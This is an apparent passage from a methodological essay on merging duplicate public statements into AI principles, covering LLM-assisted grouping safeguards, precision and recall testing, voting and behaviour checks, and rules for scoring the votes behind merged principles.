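|---|---|---|
| New responses, three per prompt | 75% | 76% |
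| Original responses, four per prompt | 61% | 58% |

So cutting about 15 criteria to four did not lower the result on the new responses and lowered it by three points on the original ones. This is good evidence that a short list can capture what most people want, but weaker evidence that the merging was faithful, because a lost criterion affects the result only if the responses differ on it. The new responses for each prompt were one popular original and two rewrites of it, so they may not have differed on many of the lost criteria. The crowd's ranking is also an average, which gives little weight to unusual views. Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants.

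### Inferring rules from disagreements

OpenAI had already used the same participants' input in a way that didn't require merging statements. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's attempt to improve the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. Participants and a reasoning model applying the Model Spec ranked the same responses, and their rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

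OpenAI also looked for the reasons behind the remaining disagreements. A reasoning model read the participants' rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the first model's rankings closer to the crowd's. OpenAI tried giving the model large batches of conversations, which should make broad patterns easier to spot, and one conversation at a time, which should bring out subtle issues. The proposals from the two methods overlapped substantially, although OpenAI gives no figure.

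The overlap suggests that batch size matters less here than it might in condensation, possibly because the method tests each proposal against people's choices, so a badly worded or over-general rule is likely to fail however the model found it. But the overlap could also come from a shared bias, since both searches relied on the same interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI also warns that the results can change with the underlying model.

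A researcher who read the feedback and proposed changes by hand found things the automated search missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI notes that this manual approach won't scale to much larger groups.

Inferring rules avoids the question of which statements count as the same, because repeated complaints become more evidence for the same change. It also makes the public's role less direct. In the 2023 experiment, participants voted on the statements that were merged into each principle, whereas here they ranked example responses, rated and wrote criteria for them, and never saw the final proposals. The method suits a developer who wants to find weak points in an existing detailed document, but is less suitable when the organisers have promised to let the public write the rules.

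### Safeguards

Organisers should give every statement an identifier and have the model return groups as lists of identifiers, without repeating the text. Simple software can then check that all 275 are there and that the model hasn't made any up. Models can drop items without warning. *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*, from the London innovation office LOTI, reports that responses went missing when LOTI pasted consultations into a chat interface, and that the model assigned themes inconsistently from one query to the next. The lists of identifiers also give the organisers most of a merge record with little extra work.

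The model should have only a few permitted actions. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026), a system for analysing interviews and similar texts, includes a prompt that lets the model keep, rename, merge or split themes and move sub-themes between them. The prompt does not allow the model to delete a sub-theme, and a merged theme must keep all the sub-themes of the themes it combines. For public statements, the equivalent rule is that every statement must end up in a group, even a group of one. Software should enforce this rule, since a model might not follow the prompt.

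It is worth telling the model not to add content, but the French study shows that this isn't enough. It is safer to have the model choose an existing statement to represent each group and return its identifier, because the model then writes no new text. If the organisers need a new sentence, the model should list the statement behind each phrase, and a coder should check the list and remove any phrase without a source.

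Finally, the organisers should repeat the grouping with the statements in a different random order each time. With ten runs, they can count how often each pair ends up together. They might accept a pair that the model groups in nine or ten runs, leave apart one that it groups at most once, and send the rest to a coder. If "The AI must be fair and impartial" joins "The AI should be fair" in six of the ten runs, a person should decide whether the difference matters. A model can make the same mistake in every run, so it helps to do some of the runs with a model from another developer.

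## Testing whether the groups are right

Organisers have to test a grouping against separate evidence, because repeated runs and agreement between coders cannot show that it is right. They can read individual pairs carefully, look at the votes, or check which responses the statements lead a model to choose.

### Precision and recall on pairs

The 275 statements form 37,675 pairs, almost all of them obviously different. Suppose 150 pairs are true duplicates, meaning a careful coder with time to read every pair would accept them. Suppose also that a grouping merges 160 pairs, 120 of which are true duplicates. It has made 40 false merges and missed 30 true duplicates.

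Precision is the share of merged pairs that are true duplicates, here 120/160 = 0.75. Recall is the share of true duplicate pairs that were merged, here 120/150 = 0.80.

Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the grouping got right, is as misleading here as the simple percentage of agreement between coders. The grouping's accuracy is 99.8%, but merging no statements at all would score 99.6%. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) warns against accuracy for the same reason in entity resolution, the task of finding database records that refer to the same person or thing, where non-matches also far outnumber matches.

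Pair counts give large groups a lot of weight. Wrongly joining two groups of five statements adds 25 false pairs and lowers precision from 0.75 to 0.65, while wrongly joining two single statements adds only one false pair. Organisers should therefore also report how many groups contain at least one statement that doesn't belong.

### Sampling pairs by similarity

Precision is easy to measure because a coder can read all 160 merged pairs in an afternoon. Recall is harder to measure because the missed duplicates could be anywhere among the other 37,515 pairs. A random sample of 400 pairs would contain only one or two true duplicates.

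It is better to divide the pairs into bands by embedding similarity and sample the high bands more heavily. The coder then scales up the result in each band:

| Similarity | Pairs | Pairs read | Duplicates found | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 200 | 100 | 55 | 110 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 1,500 | 150 | 4 | 40 |
| Below 0.60 | 35,975 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

In 400 readings, the coder sees 59 duplicates instead of one or two. Marchant and Rubinstein's method, OASIS, also shifts the sampling towards the most informative bands as labels come in. In their tests, it needed up to 83% fewer labels to produce an equally precise estimate.

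The estimate is least reliable in the bottom band, where each pair read represents about 240 others. A single duplicate there would have raised the estimated total from 150 to about 390. Finding none in 150 pairs is compatible with a duplicate rate of up to 2%, or about 700 pairs. There are probably far fewer, but duplicates that share few words, such as "The AI should tell the truth" and "Ai should not lie", are the most likely to end up in this band.

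Sampling statements instead of pairs avoids this problem. The 2022 paper *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* shows how to estimate precision and recall from a sample of records, and does so for inventors' patents. For public statements, a coder could draw 40 at random and search the whole list for duplicates of each. With 150 true pairs, the average statement has about 1.1 duplicates, so the coder would find around 44 and could check how many are in the same group as the statement they duplicate. The estimate would still have a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points, but it would not depend on the embeddings.

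Whichever sample they use, the coders shouldn't know which pairs the grouping merged. They should also measure how often they agree with each other, as with merging by hand. If two careful readers often disagree about what counts as a duplicate, a precision of 0.75 may be due as much to an unclear definition as to errors in the grouping.

### Why false merges are worse

A false merge misrepresents what people said. If a grouping merges "do not lie" with "admit uncertainty", people who asked for one rule appear to have asked for both, and their votes may count towards a principle they never saw. A missed merge leaves two similar principles in the list. This is untidy and may give the idea extra influence, but both wordings remain and someone can merge them later.

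Organisers can build this preference into a single score. The F-measure that Marchant and Rubinstein use has a weight, α, for the importance of precision:

$$F_\alpha = \frac{TP}{\alpha\,(TP+FP) + (1-\alpha)\,(TP+FN)}$$

*TP* is the number of correct merges, *FP* the number of false merges and *FN* the number of missed merges. The score equals precision at α = 1 and recall at α = 0.

Suppose a stricter grouping than the one above merges 100 pairs, 95 of them correctly. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the looser grouping scores slightly higher, at 0.77 to 0.76. With α = 0.8, the stricter one scores 0.86 and the looser one 0.76. Organisers should choose the weight before they see the results, since it can determine which grouping scores higher.

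These scores don't distinguish a slightly careless merge from a disastrous one. Merging "fair" with "fair and impartial" counts as one false pair, and so does merging a statement with its opposite. It makes sense to count merged contradictions separately and to accept none.

### What happened when four models grouped public comments

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a grouping can pass the wrong test. The study used 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about the food that shops must stock to accept benefits from SNAP, the country's main food assistance programme. Four language models read each comment, decided whether it supported or opposed the rule, and named its main argument in one or two words. The researchers repeated this with five versions of the prompt. In a second task, the models had to pick from 17 categories that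 nutrition experts had written.

Every model agreed with human labels of support or opposition for 92% to 97% of a 150-comment sample, but the models organised the arguments very differently. Llama and Mistral produced averages of 162 and 137 themes, compared with 232 for Gemini and 237 for GPT-5.4. An agency that checked only the support and opposition labels would have missed this difference.

The researchers then compared each model's most frequent answer for each comment:

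| Result for a comment | Models name the argument | Models pick from 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The first column probably overstates the disagreement. In the paper's example of a comment with four different themes, one version of the prompt produced the labels "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access". At least the first two are near-identical, so some of the disagreement the study counts comes from duplicate labels.

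The second column avoids this because the wording is fixed, but the models still agreed on only three comments in ten. Their choices matched the human category for 41% to 70% of the sample. Najera and colleagues argue that the expert categories suppress disagreement without resolving it, since a comment with several arguments has to go into one category. The same would happen if organisers asked a model to sort statements into a fixed list of principles, and agreement would rise whether or not the list fitted what people wrote.

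In a smaller part of the study, the four models and a human annotator labelled 40 comments, saw the models' labels, and could revise their own. To tell a real change of mind from a change of wording, the researchers had to merge near-identical labels. They used embeddings and average linkage to group 150 different labels into 52 clusters. They then found related labels that the software had left apart because they shared few words, and merged these by hand in two rounds, first to 39 clusters and then to 34.

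They also had to split a cluster called "Food access" because it contained both "healthy food access", an argument for the rule, and "reduced food access", an argument against it. They found this mistake by reading the cluster's members, and would not have found it by counting clusters.

The manual merges are open to question. One put "customer inconvenience" under "Reduced customer access", though customers can be inconvenienced without losing access. The merges also seem to have affected the results. In the main results, 30% of Llama's revised labels count as new ideas, compared with 50% in the appendix at the same clustering threshold. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that the main results use the manually merged clusters.

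### The voting test

Votes offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text. If two statements ask for the same thing, each opinion group should agree with one about as often as with the other.

Two statements can have the same overall support and still mean different things to voters. Suppose two opinion groups are the same size. In one, 70% agree with statement A and 40% agree with statement B, and in the other the percentages are reversed. Both statements then have 55% support overall. The two 2023 seed statements on the common good and individual liberty could produce such a pattern. Anthropic lists both as conflicting statements that failed to win consensus across the opinion groups.

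The test can only detect fairly large differences. With 139 votes on each statement, about 93 would come from the larger opinion group and 46 from the smaller. If true agreement is around 85%, the two wordings have to differ by about 10 percentage points in the larger group, or 15 in the smaller, before chance is an unlikely explanation. The people who voted on one wording were also mostly different from those who voted on the other, which adds noise and makes it hard to compare individual voters' answers.

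Passing the test is weak evidence that two statements are duplicates, because two unrelated but popular rules could both get 90% in each group. The test is much better for finding false merges than for confirming correct ones.

A failed test doesn't prove that a merge was wrong either. People may pass on a clumsy sentence and agree with a clear one that asks for the same thing. Pairs can also fail by chance. Testing each of the 53 pairs merged in 2023 within two opinion groups takes 106 comparisons, and about five would fail at the usual 5% level even if every merge were right. Organisers should treat a failure as a reason to reread the pair. The 2023 votes are public, so anyone could run this test on the published merges.

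### The behaviour test

AI principles matter for their effect on what a model does, so two principles are redundant in practice if they lead the model to choose the same responses. To test this, organisers collect prompts with two responses each and ask a model to choose between the responses under one principle, then under the other. The model should also be able to answer that a principle doesn't apply.

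The organisers then count the conflicts, meaning cases where the two principles favour opposite responses. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) makes this count for every pair of principles in a list, and also records which principle matched the human choice. The paper is about setting priorities between principles, but the same counts would show which pairs never conflict.

A raw agreement rate is hard to interpret, because one response is often better by almost any standard. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested its judge model, Llama-3-8B, on 50 questions written for the purpose, each with one response that followed a particular principle and one that didn't. The judge picked the response that followed the principle 90.0% of the time when given that principle, and still picked it 77.1% of the time when given a principle meant for a different question. So two principles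 can agree on about three-quarters of the prompts even if they have little to do with each other.

Even equivalent wordings won't always produce the same choices, because models apply a single wording inconsistently. Clifford and colleagues had six models apply identical principles to the same pairs of responses. When two models both thought a principle applied, they chose the same response only 72% of the time. A single model run twice made the same choice just over 80% of the time. If two wordings produce the same choice 80% of the time, their results may therefore match about as closely as repeated runs of one wording.

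Organisers should measure the ceiling and floor for agreement on their own prompts. Running one principle twice gives the ceiling, and comparing principles on unrelated subjects gives the floor. If the ceiling is 82% and the floor is 65%, a pair that agrees 80% of the time looks redundant, but a pair that agrees 68% of the time doesn't.

The choice of prompts matters even more. "Do not lie" and "admit uncertainty" will rarely call for different responses to requests for recipes or poems. They do when a model has only a rough idea of the answer, so the test needs prompts of that kind. Coders who have tried to write responses that break only one of two statements already have suitable material.

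### How C3AI looked for overlapping principles

Kyrychenko and colleagues ran a large version of this test. They took 185 principles from several sources, including Anthropic's constitution, psychological research on values, and the 20 most agreed and 20 most disagreed statements from the 2023 vote. Llama-3-8B used each principle to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations, making 333,000 choices in total. The researchers recorded whether each choice matched the response people had preferred, and built a network with stronger links between principles whose choices were more closely related.

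They looked for redundancy with a method that psychologists use to find questionnaire items that measure the same thing. It calculates the overlap between two items, *i* and *j*, from the link between them and their links to other items. *Exploratory Graph Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula equivalent to:

$$O_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} + \sum_m w_{im}\,w_{jm}}{1 - w_{ij} + \min(s_i, s_j)}$$

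Here *w* is the strength of a link, *m* runs over the other items, and *s* is the total strength of an item's links. Suppose two principles are linked to each other at 0.4, and each is linked at 0.3 to the same two other principles. Their overlap is (0.4 + 0.18)/(1 − 0.4 + 1.0) = 0.36. If their own link were only 0.1, the overlap would be 0.18. The usual cutoff is 0.25. In the chapter's example from a personality questionnaire, "Get angry easily" and "Get irritated easily" score 0.43.

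The researchers also required a principle to fall into the same broad cluster in nearly all of 500 repeated analyses and to have reasonably strong links within the network. Together, the three filters cut 185 principles to 14. This reduction is weak evidence of how many of the 185 were duplicates, because a unique principle could also be removed for inconsistent clustering or weak links.

To test the effect on training, the researchers applied the same filters to Anthropic's 58 principles, using 300 conversations, and kept 15. They then trained one model on all 58 and another on the 15:

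| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The short list did about as well as the long one, and clearly better against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but this doesn't show that the other 43 principles were redundant. When a judge compared the trained models' responses with the original model's on each principle, the trained models won only 45.5% and 45.9% of the time on average. By that measure, neither list made the model follow its principles better overall, so dropping some of them was unlikely to make a visible difference.

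The short list also contains near-duplicates. Four of its 15 principles ask for the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to people from other cultures. They differ only in whether they mention a non-Western audience, background or tradition, or a less industrialised or capitalist country. A human coder would surely have considered merging them. They probably stayed on the list because Llama-3-8B, a small model, applied the four wordings inconsistently, which would make its choices under them look less related than they should.

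The broad clusters are no better at identifying duplicates. All 40 statements from the 2023 vote fell into a single cluster, including the opposing pair on the common good and individual liberty. The clusters mostly group principles by source, which suggests that they reflect wording at least as much as behaviour.

Behavioural overlap is therefore best used to suggest pairs for review. The textbook chapter gives the same advice for questionnaires, warning that two items can be statistically redundant and still serve different purposes. *The Longitudinal Interplay Between Loneliness and Depressive Symptoms During Late Childhood* applied a sensible version of this rule, treating two questions as redundant only if they were alike in meaning and their overlap exceeded 0.25 both times children answered them.

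The software's rule for which item to keep is less suitable for public statements. According to *Unique Variable Analysis*, the documentation for the EGAnet package, the automatic setting keeps whichever of two redundant items overlaps less with the rest of the list. For organisers of a public vote, a better reason to keep one wording is that more people agreed with it.

### Checking that the groups are stable

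A good grouping shouldn't depend much on arbitrary choices. Organisers can repeat the grouping with another model, another threshold, or the statements in another order, and compare the pairs that each version merges. If one version merges 160 pairs, another merges 150, and they have 110 in common, together they merge 200 different pairs. The overlap is 110/200 = 0.55, so nearly half of the merges depend on which version is used.

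Changing the model is probably the most informative of these checks. In the public-comment study, the average overlap between two sets of theme labels was 0.13 when the same model used different prompts and 0.03 when the models differed. Both numbers are low because the researchers compared exact wordings, but changing the model clearly altered the labels more than changing the prompt did.

Najera and colleagues also varied the threshold for merging their labels. A stricter one gave 66 clusters instead of 52, and a looser one gave 36. The share of comments on which GPT-5.4 appeared to keep its original idea rose from 60% at the strict threshold to 82.5% at the loose one, but at all three thresholds Llama introduced the most new ideas and Gemini introduced none. Organisers should likewise check which of their own results depend on the threshold. A change from 80 groups to 75 matters little,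 but a person should decide what to do with a principle that appears at only one threshold.

### Reporting the results

Outsiders need enough information to challenge the grouping. The most useful thing to publish is the full list of groups with the original statements, along with the pairs that coders read and the coders' verdicts. Precision and recall are of little use without the definition of a duplicate, the number of pairs read in each similarity band, and the margins of error. For example, "recall of 0.80, based on 44 duplicates of 40 randomly chosen statements" is much more informative than "80% of duplicates found".

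Organisers should also name every model they used, with its version, prompt and threshold, and say what they used it for. Clifford and colleagues recommend this for constitutions in general, because the same principle can lead different models to different choices. Organisers should also say if they used the same model to propose the groups and to check whether they were right.

Finally, organisers should list the doubtful cases and explain what they decided for each. These include pairs that failed the voting test, merges that appeared in only some runs, and groups that a coder had to split. A report that lists 12 doubtful merges among 160 is more useful than one that gives only an average score, because participants can check whether their own statement was in one of them.

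## Counting the votes behind a merged principle

Once organisers have decided which statements to merge, they need a score for the merged principle. Each original statement has its own votes from its own voters, but nobody has voted on the merged text. The published merge table from the 2023 experiment gives no score for any merged principle, so the experiment offers no example to follow. But Huang and colleagues released the votes on the original statements, so outsiders can try different scoring rules.

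### Invented votes on three real statements

The merge on racism and sexism shows how much the rule can matter. The team combined a seed against racist or sexist remarks with two participants' statements, one against encouraging racism and the other against discrimination by race or sexual preference. Suppose these real statements had received the following invented votes:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | GAC |
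|---|---|---|---|
| Should not say racist or sexist things | 185 of 200 | 82 of 100 | 0.759 |
| Should not encourage racism | 38 of 40 | 18 of 20 | 0.855 |
| Should not discriminate on race or sexual preference | 27 of 30 | 14 of 20 | 0.630 |

GAC multiplies the share of one group that agrees with a statement by the share of the other group that agrees. Only the statement on discrimination falls below the real cut-off of 0.723, because 30% of the group B members who voted on it did not agree with it.

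If the organisers add up the votes, they get 250 of 270 in group A and 114 of 140 in group B, for a GAC of 0.754. The merged principle passes, and it includes the ban on discrimination, which failed on its own. If they use the lowest of the three scores instead, the merged principle gets 0.630 and fails, so all three rules are left out, including the two that passed on their own.

The real votes posed less of a problem. The statement on racist or sexist things scored 0.76, and the one on encouraging racism scored 0.83. The one on discrimination probably passed too, since the team seems to have merged only statements that had already passed.

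### What each rule assumes

The table shows the invented example under five rules. The last column includes the smoothing that Small and colleagues describe, which adds 1 to each group's agree votes and 2 to its total. The real cut-off came from smoothed scores, so the last column is the fair one to compare with it.

| Rule | GAC without smoothing | GAC with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Add all votes | 0.754 | 0.747 |
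| Average the three scores | 0.748 | 0.716 |
| Take the highest score | 0.855 | 0.802 |
| Take the lowest score | 0.630 | 0.597 |
| Keep the votes on "racist or sexist things" | 0.759 | 0.749 |

A sixth rule, counting each voter once, needs individual voting records, because the totals don't show who voted on more than one statement.

Adding all votes treats a vote on any wording as a vote on the same idea, and gives the most weight to the wording with the most votes. In the example, the statement on racist or sexist things supplies 300 of the 410 votes. Even if only half of group B had agreed with the ban on discrimination, the unsmoothed total would still be 0.728.

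The wording with the most votes is often a seed statement written by the organisers. In the released data, the 21 seed statements averaged 386 votes each, compared with about 139 for all statements that passed moderation. The seed on racist or sexist things had 366 votes, while the participant's statement on encouraging racism had 156. The extra votes don't always help the merged principle, because seeds can be less popular than participants' statements. Across the conversations Gelauff studied, 29.4% of votes on opening seeds were disagreements, compared with 17.0% on participants' statements.

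Adding votes together can also produce a higher score than any of the original statements had. Suppose 90% of group A and 50% of group B agree with one statement, and the percentages are reversed for a second statement. Each has a GAC of 0.45. If 90 of the 100 votes from each group are on the statement that group prefers, both groups show 86% agreement after the merge, and the merged principle passes with 0.74. Polis doesn't route statements differently for each group, so a case this extreme is unlikely, but something similar could happen if the groups joined at different times.

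Averaging gives every wording equal weight, whether 50 or 300 people voted on it, so rarely seen wordings have more influence than they would in a total. It also makes the result sensitive to smoothing, which lowers the score by 0.053 for the statement about encouraging racism but by only 0.009 for the one about racist or sexist things, which received many more votes. In the example, smoothing alone changes the average from a pass to a fail.

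Taking the highest score assumes that the best-liked wording shows the idea's real support and that people disliked the others only for their phrasing. This is sometimes true, since a clumsy sentence can put people off a rule they would otherwise accept. But the method favours ideas that were submitted in many wordings, because each wording is another chance to score high by chance. If three wordings all have a true score of 0.70 and a sampling error of 0.05, the highest will average about 0.74, which is enough to pass.

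Taking the lowest score rates a principle by its least popular part. This has the opposite bias, favouring ideas that only one person submitted. The lowest score among the same three wordings would average about 0.66. Taking the lowest score also makes sabotage easier, since an opponent of a rule could submit an unpopular variant and hope the organisers merge the two.

Keeping the votes of one wording is the only rule that gives a principle a score from votes on its own text, provided the organisers also keep that wording. The score then depends on which wording the coders choose. In the merge on helpfulness, the 2023 team kept the organisers' seed, which scored 0.83, over a participant's version, which scored 0.74. Both passed, so the idea would have been included either way. When only one wording passes, coders who can see the scores might choose it for that reason, which would amount to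 taking the highest score. Coders should choose the wording for its meaning before they see the votes.

The best rule depends on the kind of merge. If the statements mean the same thing, it is reasonable either to add their votes or to keep one wording with its own votes. For a compound principle, each part should pass separately, and the organisers should leave out any part that fails. In the example, that would leave a principle against saying or encouraging racist or sexist things, without the ban on discrimination. This is better than including the ban unnoticed or dropping two popular rules because of it. But even when every part passes, voters may not accept the combined wording.

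### When one person gives different answers

Suppose someone agrees that the AI should not encourage racism but disagrees that it should not discriminate on race or sexual preference. Adding all votes counts one agree and one disagree, as if two people had voted. Organisers who count each voter once have three main options:

- count the person as a supporter only if they agreed with every statement they voted on
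- count them as a supporter if they agreed with at least one
- count them as a fraction of a supporter, in this case half

For a compound principle, the strict count makes the most sense because this person has rejected something the principle requires. If the statements are two wordings of one rule, a half vote is fairer because the different answers may come from a misreading or a dislike of one phrase. If the organisers kept one of those wordings, they can use the person's vote on it.

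The strict and lenient counts both depend on how many wordings a person saw. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of agreeing with each wording, independently. Someone who votes on one wording has a 90% chance of counting as a supporter. For someone who votes on three, the chance is 73% under the strict count and 99.9% under the lenient one. A fractional count averages 90% in both cases, so it is the safest default for true duplicates.

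*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) tests methods for choosing statements so that as many voters as possible approve of at least one. Most votes on Polis are approvals, so filling in missing votes by extrapolation would have been too lenient, making a high score trivial. The researchers instead counted missing votes as disapproval. That is a sensible worst case for their purpose, but it would be far too harsh for merging statements, since most participants never see most wordings.

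Organisers also need a rule for passes. Someone who agrees with one wording and passes on a true duplicate may feel they have already answered, so it is reasonable to count them as a full supporter. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026), which combines data from several platforms, including one without neutral votes, drops passes altogether. In the 2023 data, dropping passes would raise overall agreement with the seed statement on racist or sexist things from 87% to 90%, so organisers who do this would need to recalculate the cut-off too.

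Authors' automatic agree votes add up too, so a principle merged from five participants' statements starts with five of them. These votes don't always match the authors' opinions. Gelauff predicted authors' opinions of their own statements from their other votes, which was possible for about half of the participants' submissions. In 18.5% of those cases, Gelauff predicted that the author would disagree. One vote matters little among 200, but if one of the 14 supporters in group B had written the statement on discrimination, removing that vote would lower agreement from 70% to 68%. Organisers can avoid the problem by leaving out authors' votes on their own statements.

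### How few people vote on both wordings

If the same person votes differently on two statements, that is useful evidence about whether they should be merged. If a third of the people who voted on both statements agreed with only one, the coders should read the pair again. Comparing each person's two votes is a more direct check than comparing the statements' totals, because it doesn't depend on different people having similar views.

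Unfortunately, few people vote on both. The Computational Democracy Project notes in *Sparse Matrix* that many participants will not see many of the statements. Suppose each of the 1,002 participants in 2023 had voted on 34 of the 275 statements, and Polis had shown them evenly. The expected number of people who voted on both statements in a given pair is:

$$1002 \times \frac{34}{275} \times \frac{33}{274} \approx 15$$

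Fewer than two participants would be expected to have voted on all three statements in a given set. If each participant cast 38 votes, which fits the published totals better, about 19 would be expected to have voted on both statements in a pair, and between two and three on all the statements in a set of three.

When so few people vote on both wordings, adding all the votes gives nearly the same score as counting each voter once. Two wordings with 139 votes each have 278 votes from about 263 people. If three of the 15 people who voted on both gave different answers, the strict and lenient counts would differ by about one percentage point. But 15 people, perhaps ten in the larger opinion group and five in the smaller, are far too few to show how much of each group supports both statements.

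Polis doesn't show statements evenly, so the real overlap between their voters varies a lot. Two of the seeds, on marginalised communities and historical injustices, each received more than 900 votes, so most participants must have voted on both. Polis probably showed them so often because it favours statements that help separate people into groups. Organisers mostly merge popular statements, which separate people less well. If the 366 people who voted on the seed about racist or sexist things were no more or less likely than others to see the statement on encouraging racism, about 57 people voted on both, which is enough to notice a serious conflict but too few to calculate a reliable GAC.

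Other conversations have similar limits. Across the 18 Polis datasets in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, voters saw an average of 18.2% of the statements. At that rate, in a conversation with 332 participants, the median in Gelauff's data, about 11 people would see both statements in a given pair. Overlap is much higher when the list is short or people stay longer. In one German consultation in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, the average participant voted on over half of the statements. With even exposure, at least a quarter of participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair.

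Organisers who can reach participants again can ask them to vote on the final statements instead of reconstructing support from old votes. In a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), all participants rated their agreement with every final statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. The researchers added this vote because AI and human experts had shaped the texts and could have introduced errors or bias.

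### Which opinion groups to use

GAC also depends on the opinion groups, which merging can change. Polis forms them from the table of votes, so replacing three columns with one may move some people to another group or even change the number of groups. That number can change even without merging. When Gelauff regrouped 112 conversations from their final votes, 42 had a different number of groups than Polis had reported, usually a higher one.

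Each additional group tends to lower the score. A statement with 85% agreement in every group has a GAC of 0.72 with two groups and 0.61 with three. Organisers should therefore keep the original groups when they score merged principles. Otherwise, a principle might fail because the software divided the participants differently.

### Selecting before or after merging

The released votes are further evidence that the 2023 team selected statements before merging them. At least 39 of the 72 statements in the merge table were posted in the first four days of voting, and all 39 scored above the 0.723 cut-off. The lowest, on not having definite answers to everything, scored 0.725. If the team had merged statements from the whole list, where the median score was 0.70, some of the 39 would almost certainly have scored below the cut-off. The seed statement on balancing both sides of political issues,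 which is missing from the table, scored 0.64.

When organisers select statements before merging them, the rule for combining votes has little effect on which principles are included. Each statement has already passed on its own, so the highest, lowest and average scores must also pass, and the score from their pooled votes nearly always will. For example, the three statements on people with disabilities scored 0.83, 0.85 and 0.87, and pooling their votes gives 0.86. The rule matters mainly when organisers merge first, or when they later use the scores to give some principles more weight.

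However, selecting first has much the same effect as taking the highest score. An idea gets in if any of its wordings passes, and the votes on the wordings that failed no longer count. Merging first and adding the votes uses all the evidence. The table compares the chances of passing for an idea just below the cut-off and one just above it, assuming a sampling error of 0.05 for each wording and the same true score for all of them:

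| True score | One wording | Three wordings, select first | Three wordings, merge first and add votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32% | 69% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 97% | 83% |

Merging first keeps out the weaker idea more reliably, because the total is more precise than any single score. But it is somewhat less likely to let in the stronger idea, which has three chances to pass under selection.

These figures assume that the merges are correct. Merging first can let in a rule that failed alone if the merge is wrong, as with the ban on discrimination in the invented example. A real case is less clear. "The AI should know and respect all religions" scored 0.722, about 0.001 below the cut-off. A related statement, on encouraging acceptance of all religions and economic backgrounds, scored 0.764. If the team had merged them first and added their votes, the pair would have scored about 0.755.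 That would have been a fair way to include the idea of respect, but it could also have brought in a requirement to know about every religion, which the other statement doesn't mention.

A mixed order would avoid most of these problems. Organisers could first merge the statements that mean the same thing, add up their votes, and select from the resulting list. They would combine different ideas into compound principles only afterwards, if at all, so every idea in the final text would have been selected on its own votes.

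### The effect of a fixed number of ideas

The cut-off of 0.723 depended on how the team counted its 95 ideas. Repeated ideas didn't count toward the 95, so about 113 statements passed. If the team had counted every statement as a separate idea, it would have stopped after 95 statements, at a higher score. Splitting statements more finely would also have made it stop sooner.

The number of places is fixed, so if a merge gave the ban on discrimination a place, the idea at the bottom of the list would lose its place. The statement on not having definite answers to everything is only just above the cut-off, so it would be one of the first at risk, even though its votes had not changed. Merging first would also produce a new ranking and therefore a new cut-off, so comparing the merged score of 0.754 with 0.723 is only a rough guide.

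A high score didn't guarantee a place either. "AI should cite the sources of the information it is providing, when possible" scored 0.91, but neither the merge table nor the constitution includes it. The team may have seen it as a request for a product feature or as technically infeasible. Huang and colleagues list both as reasons for excluding statements. But it had passed moderation and received votes, and the published accounts don't explain why it was left out. If the team removed it after the vote, the removal also made room for an idea with less support.

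Organisers who want a fixed number of ideas should decide which statements to exclude and which to merge before they look at the ranking. Otherwise, they could change which ideas make the list by merging two similar statements near the top.

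## Whether a merged principle keeps its parts' endorsement

Any score organisers give a merged principle comes from votes on other sentences. In the 2023 experiment, all but three or four of the 26 real merges produced a sentence that no participant had seen. Whether the original supporters would accept the new sentence depends on how it relates to the old ones.

A true paraphrase probably keeps the original statement's support. Someone who agreed with "AI should not have bias" has little reason to reject "The AI should be unbiased". A compound principle is riskier because it combines several requirements, and someone who supports one may not want the others.

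A more general principle also covers cases that its supporters never considered. Suppose two popular statements are "The AI should not help write phishing emails" and "The AI should not help write fake reviews". If the organisers merge them into "The AI should not help anyone deceive others", the new principle also forbids help with surprise parties and card tricks.

If 90% of people support each of two statements, the possible support for a merged version is:

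| Merged version | Lowest possible support | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of both | 90% | 90% |
| Compound of both | 80% | 90% |
| More general rule | 0% | 90% |

These limits assume that people answer consistently, so that anyone who accepts a rule also accepts whatever follows from it. The general rule has no guaranteed minimum level of support because a person can support both original bans and still think the wider one goes too far.

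### How much support a compound can lose

If three statements each have 80% support, the share of people who agree with all three can be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It is 80% if the people who don't agree are the same for every statement. If they are different people each time, 60% fail to agree with at least one statement, which leaves 40% who agree with all three. If people's answers to the three statements were unrelated, the share would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

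For *n* statements with support $p_1$ to $p_n$, the limits are:

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i-(n-1)\right)\ \le\ P(\text{agree with all})\ \le\ \min_i\, p_i$$

The lower limit drops quickly as the organisers add parts:

| Support for each part | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 85% | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
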